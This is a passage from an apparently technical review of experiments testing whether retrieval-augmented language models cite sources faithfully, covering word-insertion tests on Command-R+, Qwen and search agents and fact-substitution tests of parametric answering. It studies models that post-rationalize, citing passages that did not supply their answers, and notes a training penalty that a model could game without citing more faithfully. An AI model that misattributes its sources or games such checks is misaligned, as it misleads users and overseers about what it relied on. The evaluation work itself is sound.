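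If the discarded cases go back into the denominator, the rate falls to 273 of 702, or 39%. This shows how much the headline rate depends on the filter, but 39% isn't a better estimate, because nobody knows what the discarded cases would have shown.

Both figures come from tests that planted words from the model's answer in a document, so neither measures the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The original experiment also had no run with nothing planted, but *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* later added one in its reproduction.

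The test could overstate or understate the ordinary rate of unfaithful citations. Suppose a model takes every answer from document 1 and cites that document, but also cites any other document that contains the same words. It would cite the planted document every time, for a rate of 100%, even though all its citations of document 1 would be faithful. A model that answers everything from memory but cites only documents that truly support the claim would never cite the Nixon passage, so its rate would be 0% despite every citation being unfaithful.

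The Carl Weathers example looks more like the first of these models. Command-R+ kept its citations of documents 1 and 2 and added one of the Nixon passage. The new citation is unfaithful, but the test doesn't show whether the model got the name from document 1, document 2 or memory. The insertion test gives evidence about how the model finds documents to cite, but hardly any about whether it produced the answer from memory, which is the other half of post-rationalization.

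The planted citations still give some reason to doubt the ordinary ones. If Command-R+ cites the Nixon passage because it contains "Carl Weathers", it may well have cited documents 1 and 2 for the same reason, whether or not either was the source. Those citations would then be correct mainly because documents that contain an answer's words often support the answer too, which would be good reason to distrust them as a record of what the model used. But this argument assumes that the model chose the ordinary citations in the same way as the planted one, and we can't use it to convert 12% or 57% into a rate for ordinary answers.

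### Selected documents and cited documents

Wallat and colleagues had another reason to doubt the citations. As noted earlier, Command-R+'s final citations often don't match the documents it selects for citation in its second step. The paper's text says that the model cited every selected document in only 46% of cases, but the paper's counts give 57% (unrelated to the 57% from the insertion test). Excluding the questions that the model declined to answer raises the share to 61%.

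Even at 61%, the mismatch is large. Wallat and colleagues suppose that Cohere trained the model to cite only documents it had already selected, and they say the mismatch makes them question how faithful the citations are. The mismatch would be a bad sign if the list recorded which documents the model was going to use.

The prompt suggests that it doesn't. Cohere has the model list the documents that "contain facts that should be cited in a good answer" once for the whole answer, before writing any of it. The answers are short, so the model may select four documents and then write something that needs only two. Apart from refusals, nearly all the mismatches were answers that cited only some of the documents the model had selected.

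Dropping a selected document can make the citations more faithful, for example if the model selects document 3 but never uses it. A perfect match between the selected and cited documents wouldn't prove much, because a model could select documents by their wording and then cite exactly those without having drawn on any of them.

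## Controls and rival explanations for the insertion test

The original insertion test had no control run without planted words, so it couldn't show how often the model would have cited the same document anyway. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a much smaller model and four datasets. Their results establish that planting a few words changes which documents the model cites. The reason is less clear, and several possible explanations don't involve the model answering from memory.

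### The Heath Ledger case

Khan and Bhuyan tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on roughly 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses web text. BM25 supplied five passages per question.

The researchers prompted the model to answer using only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. They discarded any answer with a sentence that broke the format. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so identical prompts should give identical answers.

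One of their cases starts from the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*.

1. The model answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cites passage 1, from the Wikipedia article on Ledger, which says so.
2. The researchers take four consecutive words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and append them to passage 4. This is a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon, and it mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
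3. The model answers again from the same five passages, with passage 4 altered.
4. A script finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and checks which passage it cites.

The model named Ledger again, but this time it cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

Command-R+ marks the words that each citation covers, but Qwen doesn't, so the researchers planted the four consecutive words with the most characters. They counted two sentences as a match if the number of words they shared, divided by the number of distinct words across the two, was at least 0.3. This threshold is low enough that the script could treat a different claim as the same one. For example, "Jack Nicholson plays the Joker in Batman" would score 0.45 against the Ledger sentence.

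The one-citation rule also changes what a positive result means. Command-R+ could add the Nixon passage to its existing citations, but Qwen could cite the cartoon only by dropping the Ledger article. Replacing a citation is a more serious failure than adding one, but it is also less likely if the model would otherwise have cited both, so the rates from the two experiments aren't comparable.

### Subtracting the rate with nothing planted

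Khan and Bhuyan report an attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | nothing planted)

The second term depends on where the words go. It is zero by construction when they go into a retrieved passage that the researchers chose because the model hadn't cited it for the claim. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, so greedy decoding reproduces the original answer, which lacks that citation. The only exceptions they found were six records from RAGTruth answers that repeated an identical sentence.

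This argument fails for a system whose output varies between runs. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers from identical inputs, and its decision whether to cite a particular document flipped in 15% of cases. With a system like that, a passage that went uncited in one run would sometimes be cited in the next even if nothing had been planted. Repeating the insertion test on such a system therefore requires running the control, preferably several times per question.

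In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question and planted the words there. The control now has to be measured, because a model might cite the foreign passage even without the planted words. Across all the models they tested, this happened 17 times in 7,625 records, or 0.2%, so subtracting the control rate leaves the raw rate nearly unchanged.

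The third version shows that a raw rate can be very misleading. The researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and one of their scoring rules counted any citation of that passage in the new answer, even one supporting that other sentence. Under this rule, the rate was 90% on RAGTruth (558 of 623 records) and between 79% and 84% on the other datasets, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization.

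But the original answers cited those passages in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected them that way. The control was therefore already at its maximum, and the effect could not have been positive under this scoring rule. Subtracting the control gives −10.4 points on RAGTruth and between −15.9 and −21.1 on the others. Planting the words hadn't made the citations more faithful. The edits had changed some answers, and some of those no longer cited the passage.

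When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect was positive again, between 10.6 and 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues had also looked for the citation on the same statement, so the 100% control doesn't affect their result for this kind of document, though they may have had a smaller control.

### How often the citation moved

The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which count only citations on the matching sentence. The first column of results is the main measure, with 95% intervals in brackets.

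| Dataset | Uncited passage | Foreign passage | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 2.1% | 10.6% |

The effect is real. The main measure met the threshold that Khan and Bhuyan set before scoring, which was an effect of at least 8 points on three of the four datasets, with intervals that exclude zero. The last column is less reliable because only RAGTruth had enough separate questions for that version.

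RAGTruth's main rate is far below the others. Its passages come from the web and its answers are longer, but the researchers can't tell which of these differences explains the lower rate. Either way, a rate from one dataset describes a model poorly.

The paper summarizes the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the three datasets together give 145 of 1,123 claims, which is closer to one in eight. More seriously, neither this figure nor the 57% from the original test is a rate for ordinary answers.

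As in the original test, some of the moves in the first column may have been to passages that support the claim. The one-citation rule adds to the problem. If passages 1 and 3 both named Ledger, the model had to leave one uncited, and the planted words might have affected which of the two good sources it cited. This seems especially likely on Natural Questions, where all five passages came from a single document for 37% of questions.

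The foreign-passage column largely avoids this problem, and its rate on QAMPARI and HAGRID is only about half as high. Supporting passages may not explain the whole gap, because a model sensitive to topic would also avoid foreign passages. But between 2% and 11% of claims still received a citation to a passage unrelated to the question. The foreign passage also replaced one of the five passages instead of being added as a sixth, which removes one source of unevenness in the original comparison.

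### Filtering on the planted words

Wallat and colleagues kept only the cases in which the original words reappeared in the second answer. Khan and Bhuyan kept all cases, because the chosen four words, which the model had already written once, reappeared in 60–74% of answers even with nothing planted. Their reappearance therefore doesn't show that the planting had any effect.

The filter can also bias the rate. Suppose that the altered context would lead the model to phrase an answer differently, but it then copies the planted words and cites the passage they came from. That case passes the filter because the planting worked. Another answer that changes its wording and keeps its old citation fails the filter and disappears from the denominator. Both push the rate up. (If the planted words made some answers reappear with their old citations, that would push it down, so the direction isn't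 certain.)

Keeping every record avoids this but relies on the loose sentence matching. It also makes the rate somewhat conservative, because an answer that no longer contains a matching sentence can't count as a moved citation.

### Three search agents

Khan and Bhuyan wanted the control mainly for a comparison. A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and then answers. Developers now train such agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the agent attempts a question, a program checks its final answer against a reference, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. An agent that learns to find correct answers this way may also learn to cite the passages it used.

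The agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the researchers could compare each agent with its base model. They used a difference-in-differences, the agent's attributable rate minus the base model's on the same dataset. On Natural Questions, the rate was 12.8% for Search-R1 and 14.0% for the base model, a difference of −1.2 points, which means the agent's citations moved less often than the base model's.

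| Dataset | Base rate | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

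No agent improved detectably on any dataset. That isn't surprising, because the rewards don't depend on citations. An agent that answers correctly gets the same reward even if it cites the wrong passage.

The result doesn't rule out a moderate improvement. The researchers estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a fall of 7 points would halve the base rate, and the interval for Search-R1 only just excludes a fall that large. On RAGTruth, the base rate is 2.9%, so it couldn't fall by 7 points. The paper's statement that this kind of training leaves post-rationalization "untouched" is therefore too strong.

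The only statistically significant difference was in the wrong direction. On RAGTruth, R-Search's citations moved 3.0 points more often than the base model's (p = 0.002 after correction for testing three agents). The difference was also positive on the other datasets. However, it wasn't significant when the researchers planted the words in foreign passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer. R-Search also declined the fewest questions of the four models, so its rate includes answers to questions that the others may have skipped.

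These results all come from a setting the agents weren't trained for. The researchers switched off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in retrieval couldn't affect the comparison. Some agents may have performed poorly as a result. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Agents might also cite more faithfully when they choose their own searches, which this experiment wouldn't show. The experiment also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from other effects of further training, because no model was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

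### Obedience to the prompt

The prompt told Qwen to answer only from the numbered passages, and after the planting, passage 4 contains "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing passage 4 could therefore count as following the instruction. They also acknowledge that they haven't read a sample of the moved citations to see how often this explanation fits.

Their own example shows that the problem is worse than they suggest. The planted words, "Heath Ledger plays the", have a subject and a verb and come at the end of a cartoon passage about the Joker, so a reader can easily guess the missing word. The Nixon passage offered no such help with "Carl Weathers". The insertion test depends on planting too little text to state the claim, but a four-word window chosen by counting characters can include half of the claim.

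Still, obedience is a weak justification for the new citation. Passage 1 explicitly states that Ledger played the Joker, yet the model switched its citation to a sentence fragment. The justification is even weaker with a foreign passage, because the text around the fragment doesn't help complete the claim.

A rival explanation that matters more for the diagnosis is obedience, in which the model treats the planted words as evidence and takes part of its second answer from them. If this happened, the citation of passage 4 would correctly identify a passage that influenced the answer, even though the passage doesn't properly support the claim. This would be nearly the opposite of post-rationalization, in which the model cites a passage that didn't influence its answer.

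### From a moved citation to the source of the answer

In the Ledger case, both runs supplied passages, including one that gave the answer, so neither shows what the model knew or whether it used that knowledge. Khan and Bhuyan write that "the model knew the answer", which is probably true, since the film is famous.

A model could write its answer and choose its citations through largely separate processes, and planting words interferes most directly with the choice of citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) considers the possibility that models choose citations by shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the question and the document. Such a model would fail the insertion test regardless of which sources its answers came from.

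Abbas and colleagues measured whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. In their QAMPARI experiment, which used the same model, Qwen kept its original number in only 3 of 124 claims (2.4%) when they replaced a number in the passages, whereas planted words moved 9.1% of its citations. There is no reason to expect these rates to match, because the two tests measure different things. We also shouldn't read much into the size of the gap, because three cases are very few and the experiments used different prompts and kinds of claim.

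The moved citation doesn't show that the original was unfaithful either. A citation is faithful if the cited passage supplied the answer, however the model picked the citation number. If the Ledger article supplied the answer, citing passage 1 was faithful, even if the model picked it by matching words and would have dropped it for a closer match.

Suppose a model usually keeps track of which passage it copied from, but an exact four-word match elsewhere can make it cite the wrong one. Its ordinary citations would still be mostly faithful as long as such matches were rare in ordinary passages. Another model might keep no record of what it used and always cite the passage with the most matching words. Both would cite the cartoon. The insertion test shows that their citations can be moved, which is a good reason for caution, but it can't distinguish between the two models.

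A low rate of citations following the planted words is also inconclusive. This matters because Khan and Bhuyan propose using the test in training, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows those words. A model could avoid the penalty by always citing the first passage or by learning to ignore sentence fragments at the ends of passages, and neither would make its citations reflect more accurately what it used.

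### Side effects of the insertion

The reappearance figures cast doubt on the test's assumption that the insertion doesn't change what the model bases its answer on. With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, the original four words should reappear every time. The 60–74% reappearance rates therefore presumably come from the control in which a foreign passage replaced an uncited one. If so, replacing one uncited passage changed the wording in at least a quarter of answers.

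A change in wording between runs doesn't prove that the answer's source changed, but the model may have used the passages differently. In that case, the second run is weak evidence about the first. This could also happen when the wording stays the same, and it wouldn't be visible in the output.

The no-planting control, which in the main version is the unedited prompt, doesn't solve this. Subtracting its rate shows that the insertion caused the citation to move. But the insertion repeats the answer's words, lengthens the passage, and leaves a broken sentence at the end, and the attributable rate combines the effects of all three.

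Khan and Bhuyan always insert the words at the end of the passage, which they list as a limitation. Their prompt puts the question after the passages, so words inserted in passage 5 are the last text before the question. A model might give extra weight to words in that position regardless of their meaning.

Related research shows that position can matter, although it concerns the order of the sources, not the place of words within one.

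- In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), the researchers showed models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's rate hardly changed.
- Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, ran 252,000 trials with two competing sources on six models. Relevance to the topic and position in the list had the most influence on which source the model cited first.
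- Selvam and Ghosh found that documents in first place received citations 42 points more often than those in fifth. Moving a document above a matched competitor raised its chance of a citation by only 7.9 points, and by nothing in a second set of pairs.

List order alone can't explain the main result of the insertion test, because every passage keeps its number. But these studies disagree too much about the size of position effects for anyone to guess the effect of adding words to the end of a passage.

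### Controls that could separate the explanations

The controls below vary what is planted and where. No published insertion test on citations appears to have done this, so these controls are proposals based on the objections above. Each would use the same questions and target passages as the original planting.

| Control | In the Ledger case | If the citation moves just as often |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words of equal length | "Brian Walker sells the" | The edit itself moves citations, whatever the words |
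| The same words scrambled | "the plays Ledger Heath" | Individual words are enough, without a readable phrase |
| A paraphrase | A description of Ledger that avoids his name | The model responds to meaning more than exact wording |
| The same words at a random position | The fragment between two earlier sentences | The end of the passage has no special effect |

The first control is the most important, because it gives a better quantity to report:

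word-matching effect = P(cited | answer's words planted) − P(cited | unrelated words planted)

If unrelated words moved the citation for 3% of claims on Natural Questions, the word-matching effect would be 11 points, not the published 14. If they moved it for 12%, word matching would account for only 2 of the 14 points. The first outcome seems much more likely, but nobody has checked.

Related research has used similar controls. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, put words from a search query into random and irrelevant passages, then asked nine language models how relevant the passages were. The query words strongly influenced the models' judgements even when the rest of the passage was irrelevant. One of the nine was Command-R+, so word matching is a plausible explanation for its citations too. *When More Becomes Less* (2026)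 studied the effect of repeating a word by comparing the repeated word with random filler of the same length, words of similar meaning, and repetitions of an unrelated word. Only exact repetition produced the effect, which a comparison with nothing inserted couldn't have shown.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) warns that shuffling words also disrupts fluency and local syntax, so it doesn't isolate meaning. If the scrambled version, "the plays Ledger Heath", moved fewer citations, the model might have missed the phrase's meaning or ignored text that looked like garbage.

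Names are hard to paraphrase because they have no synonyms, and a description long enough to identify Heath Ledger might add support that the original fragment lacked. It would be better to start with claims that are easy to reword. For a claim about when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, for example, a researcher could plant "began carrying cars in" instead of "opened to traffic in".

To check the obedience explanation, people could read each target passage before and after the insertion and judge whether it supports the claim. Cases like the cartoon passage, where the surrounding text helps complete the fragment, could then go in a separate group. If citations moved almost only in that group, the models would be reading the planted words as evidence. If citations moved just as often in passages like Nixon's speech, word matching would be the better explanation.

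Each control would need to be run more than once, on enough questions. Selvam and Ghosh rearranged a document's exact words into a list and found that the model cited the list version 6.7 points more often across 113 pairs of documents. In a subset that they ran twice, the average effect was −5.0 points. Cost is a poor reason to skip this work, at least for small models, because Khan and Bhuyan ran the foreign-passage control in about ten hours on free hardware.

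## The substitution test: changing a fact in the passages

The substitution test examines where an answer came from more directly than the insertion test, which gives little evidence of this because it checks whether a citation moves. Researchers replace a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one, ask the question again, and see which version appears in the answer. Suppose they change the date of the first iPhone to 1967. If the model answers 1967, the year almost certainly came from the passages. If it still answers 2007, the year must have come from somewhere else, most likely parametric memory.

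### From entity swaps to provenance labels

The method comes from research on question-answering models that did not cite sources. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote software that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location, then replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The software changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", but when a model was asked whom the US had fought in the First World War, it still answered "Germany".

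They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and summarized its behaviour on the edited passages as a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer for 20 of 100 edited passages, the substitute for 50, and something else for 30. The ratio is 20/70, or 29%, which leaves out the 30 other answers. Such answers were common, and in one sample of 40, the model had made up nearly half. Even when Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", models gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Strict scoring explains part of this, but an edit can apparently change a model's answer even when it doesn't contradict anything.

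The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion for questions whose answers had appeared in training. These models read a single passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) extended the method to models that read many retrieved passages and found that they seldom kept the memorized answer if the retriever usually found passages containing the right one.

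By April 2026, Ju, Wang and Zhang had automated the procedure on a large scale in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026). Their software draws each replacement from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers, and it produced 99,094 edited examples from 174,640 questions. They explain that the facts have to conflict because otherwise a model that agrees with its passage may already have known the answer.

The dataset is meant mainly for training, and the paper reports no model results. An AI agent did the research and drafted the paper under human supervision. The automatic checks confirm that the new name is present but not that the passage still makes sense, so in one example the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois".

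Another example may not contain an edit. Its question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and its new answer is "Sri Lanka", but the passage printed beside it still has "the Maldives". Ju and colleagues audited 200 examples and found no original answers left in the passages, but they took all 200 from SQuAD, one of their two source datasets, and this example comes from the other. If the passage in the dataset matches the printed one, a model that correctly reads "the Maldives" from it would be counted as answering from memory.

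### One date through every outcome

Abbas and colleagues adapted entity substitution to answers with citations. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A script finds a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The script replaces that value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
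4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. The script searches the new answer for the true and false values and labels the claim.

One of their questions asks when Apple made the first iPhone. The edited passages replace the true year, 2007, with 1967. The first answer in the table is a shortened version of one that Qwen2.5-7B gave, and the others are invented to show the remaining outcomes.

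| Second answer | Values found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Apple released it on June 29, 1967. | False only | Contextual |
| Apple released it on June 29, 2007. | True only | Parametric |
| It came out in 1967, but I know it as 2007, so the source looks wrong. | Both, with an objection | Contextual in the published rates |
| It came out in 1967 or 2007. | Both, without an objection | Undetermined |
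| It came out in the late 2000s. | Neither | Undetermined |

The reported rate leaves out the undetermined cases, so it has the same form as the memorization ratio:

parametric rate = parametric claims / (parametric claims + contextual claims)

The label applies to one value, which may not be what the user asked about. Another question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages dated the film to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Jerry Reed played the part, gave the true year, 1977, in brackets, and cited three passages. The claim counts as parametric because of the year, but the actor's name, which the user wanted, could still have come from the cited passages.

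### Rates for six models

The main experiment used 800 questions per model from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with answers several sentences long. Each model received five passages and two example answers that showed it how to cite.

| Model | Parametric / decided claims | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 / 498 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 / 417 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) |
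| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 / 456 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 426 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 / 420 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 446 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) |

These models mostly reported the false value. Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, as Longpre and colleagues also found, but much of the evidence for this trend comes from the smallest model. Only five of the ten pairs of Qwen models have non-overlapping intervals, and four of those pairs include the 0.5B model. The 3B and 7B models have nearly the same rate. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B has nearly twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B.

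Larger models may keep more of their original answers because they know more. Of the claims Qwen2.5-7B could state without any passages, 13.2% were parametric, compared with 2.9% of the claims it couldn't.

The 2.9% amounts to six claims in which the model reported the true value, even though it couldn't produce that value unaided and the script had removed it from the passages. Other details in the passages may have helped the model recall the value. The value may also have survived in a form that the script missed, such as "two years after 2005" for 2007, in which case the parametric label would be wrong.

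Adding four example answers to the prompt also raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.4% to 12.6%, while the number of passages made no detectable difference. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite more readily, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. That would increase the number of parametric claims, but it doesn't obviously explain why their share rose.

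Readers could not identify parametric claims by looking for missing citations. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of parametric claims had a citation, about the same share as for contextual claims.

### How far the date moves

The rate depends heavily on how far the false year is from the true one. The main results come from shifts of 18 to 40 years.

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
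|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

For the 7B model, the rate more than triples from the smallest shift to the largest, with no change to the model or its training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had found the same tendency in three models, using false years up to a century from the truth. One question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct year is 1976, and GPT-4o answered 1975 without a passage. It accepted 1965 when the passage gave that year, but went back to 1975 when the passage gave 1899. (When the passage gave 1987, it answered 1977, which would count as undetermined here.) *Task Matters* (2025), whose tests include GPT-5.2, also found that models follow their memory more when the passage is less plausible.

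A model is right to reject an impossible date. Abbas and colleagues recognize this and say their rate is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence than as provenance. They consider the smallest shift the closest to a measure of provenance, which seems right. With that shift, the rate for the 7B model is 4.6% instead of 8.2%.

Some of the shifts were also much larger than the default range would lead one to expect. The script treats only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplies any others, so it moved the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, a shift of 829 years. Qwen2.5-7B kept 1037, so the claim counted as parametric. This and other faults in how the script handles numbers affected only 25 of that model's decided claims, and leaving those claims out changes its rate from 8.2% to 8.0%.

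An edited fact can also contradict the text around it. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) reports an argument that models rely less on edited passages because the text is no longer coherent. A passage that dates the first iPhone to 1967 but still describes its competitors from the 2000s contradicts itself, and a model might disregard the year for that reason. Even a small shift in a date can create a contradiction if it puts a person's first election before the campaign. Varying the size of the shift doesn't show whether a model disregarded the new date because it conflicted with the model's memory or because the passage was incoherent, since larger shifts usually make both problems worse.

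### The year left in the title

The first version of the protocol edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore contain the year 2029 in its body. If the model answered 2016, the protocol labelled the claim parametric, even though the model might have read the year in the title.

Abbas and colleagues discovered this when annotators checked the script's labels and disagreed with 18 of 97. Unedited titles caused 15 of those disagreements. Across the conditions tested, 31% to 95% of the claims labelled parametric still had the true value visible in a title or the question. The corrected protocol edits the titles and drops any case in which the question contains the value.

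| Model | Dataset | Corrected rate | First rate | First rate as a multiple of the corrected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% | 6.8 |

The paper says that the flaw roughly doubled the rates. That fits ASQA on average, but the uncorrected rate was more than three times the corrected one on ELI5, a dataset of long explanations, and nearly seven times on QAMPARI. These two multiples are very rough because the corrected rates rest on four and three parametric claims, respectively. The flaw also made the results look more consistent across datasets than they were. All five uncorrected rates fell between 12% and 22%, which the researchers first took for a stable finding.

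A leftover value gives the model something to copy, but it might also reinforce the model's memory of the original fact. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models real documents that corrected their wrong answers. A model was more likely to stick with its wrong answer if that answer also appeared somewhere in the document. Similarly, a year left in a title could strengthen a memory that the model would otherwise have abandoned. Neither label would then be right, because the answer would depend on both the passage and the model's memory.

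### Answers that report the false date and object to it

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the edited fact as its answer and then added that it might be wrong, which the protocol hadn't anticipated. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, with passages edited to say 2029, it answered December 20, 2029, cited two passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error in the information provided.

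Abbas and colleagues call a case conflict-flagged if the answer contains both the true and false values and an objection to the source. They found 140 such cases for Qwen2.5-14B, about a quarter of its records, but only five for Llama-3.1-8B, one for Qwen2.5-7B, and none for the smaller models. They identified objections using a list of phrases they wrote after reading the 14B model's outputs, which could exaggerate the difference. But there was also a difference in a check that didn't use the list, where 58% of the 14B model's undecided answers contained both values, compared with 16% for the 7B model.

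The original rule discarded these cases because both values were present. The published rate counts them as contextual, on the grounds that the answer does assert the false value. The choice matters a good deal:

- counted as contextual: 56 / 420 = 13.3%
- left out: 56 / (420 − 140) = 56 / 280 = 20.0%

Whether the flagged cases count as contextual also changes the ranking of the models. Leaving out Llama's five flagged cases gives 70/441, or 15.9%. Llama therefore has a higher rate than Qwen2.5-14B if the flagged cases count, and a lower one if they don't. The paper uses both treatments without saying so. Its 13.3% for the 14B model is based on 364 contextual claims, but its figures on how often claims carry citations include only 224, because they leave out the 140 flagged ones.

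Counting answers that give both years as contextual seems right for identifying the source of the false year, since the model can only have got it from the passages. But the model also produced the true year from memory. If the passages had not been changed, both sources would have given it the true year, and the label doesn't show which one it would have used.

Future dates alone don't explain which cases the model flagged. About 20% of the flagged cases involved the year 2029, compared with 15.8% of cases overall, a difference that could easily be chance. The model also flagged 43 cases in which the shift was only two to five years. These flags complicate the test because a model that detects something wrong with the passages may treat them differently from ordinary ones. The problem could be worse with larger models, but nobody has run this protocol on a model with more than 14 billion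 parameters.

### What the annotators could check

After correcting the title problem, Abbas and colleagues had three annotators judge 120 items from Qwen2.5-14B, chosen to balance the two labels. The annotators saw the question, the edited passages and the model's answer, but were not told the script's label or which value the script had changed. Their majority label matched the script's on 82.8% of the items that could be compared, with a kappa of 0.658.

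In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the script labeled the answer contextual and the majority of annotators labeled it parametric. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues think that people read a plainly false answer as the model's own mistake, even when it faithfully repeats the passage. Another possibility is that the annotators correctly took the objection as evidence of memory.

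The disagreements are therefore mainly about how to classify the flagged answers. If the majority was right about them, the 13.3% is too low. Without those 15, only five disagreements remain, which suggests that the script reads straightforward answers well.

But this doesn't show that the labels correctly record where an answer came from. The annotators judged the second answer, which the model wrote from the altered passages, and they couldn't see how the model had produced either answer. They can confirm that an answer says 2007 when the passages say 1967, which helps catch mistakes like the unedited titles. The annotation also covered one model, so it doesn't show that the labels are equally reliable for the other five.

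### Entailment checkers on edited passages

These labels also let Abbas and colleagues test whether an entailment checker can find parametric claims. They had a checker compare each claim with every retrieved passage and kept the highest support score. If low support indicated a parametric claim, the AUROC would be well above 0.5. It averaged 0.514 across the six models, and every interval included 0.5. Three other checkers did little better. The average across all 24 combinations of checker and model was 0.532, and the highest value, 0.650, came from the model with only six parametric claims.

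The paper calls the failure structural, arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the checker finds support whether or not the model used the passage. This explains ordinary post-rationalization well, but it doesn't fit this experiment.

The checkers read the edited passages. If the model answered 2007 from memory, it had no supporting passage to cite, because the edit had changed 2007 to 1967 in every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 parametric cases, but in 96.5% of the contextual cases with a citation. A competent checker should have easily separated the two groups by finding the parametric claims unsupported and the contextual ones supported.

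A much simpler rule, flagging every claim whose value is missing from its cited passage, would have done so. It catches all 35 parametric claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of the contextual ones, for an AUROC of about 0.98. The rule would be useless on ordinary passages, and it works here largely because the script created the labels by removing those values. But it shows that the text the checkers read contained enough information to separate the two kinds of claim.

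The checker's scores suggest that it failed to compare the numbers. Given only the cited passage, it assigned an average support score of 0.329 to parametric claims, which the passages contradicted, and 0.214 to contextual claims, whose values the passages nearly always contained. Long passages or sentences with several claims could also have caused errors. The failure isn't very surprising, because Ding and colleagues' audit found that such checkers can perform close to chance even on their ordinary task.

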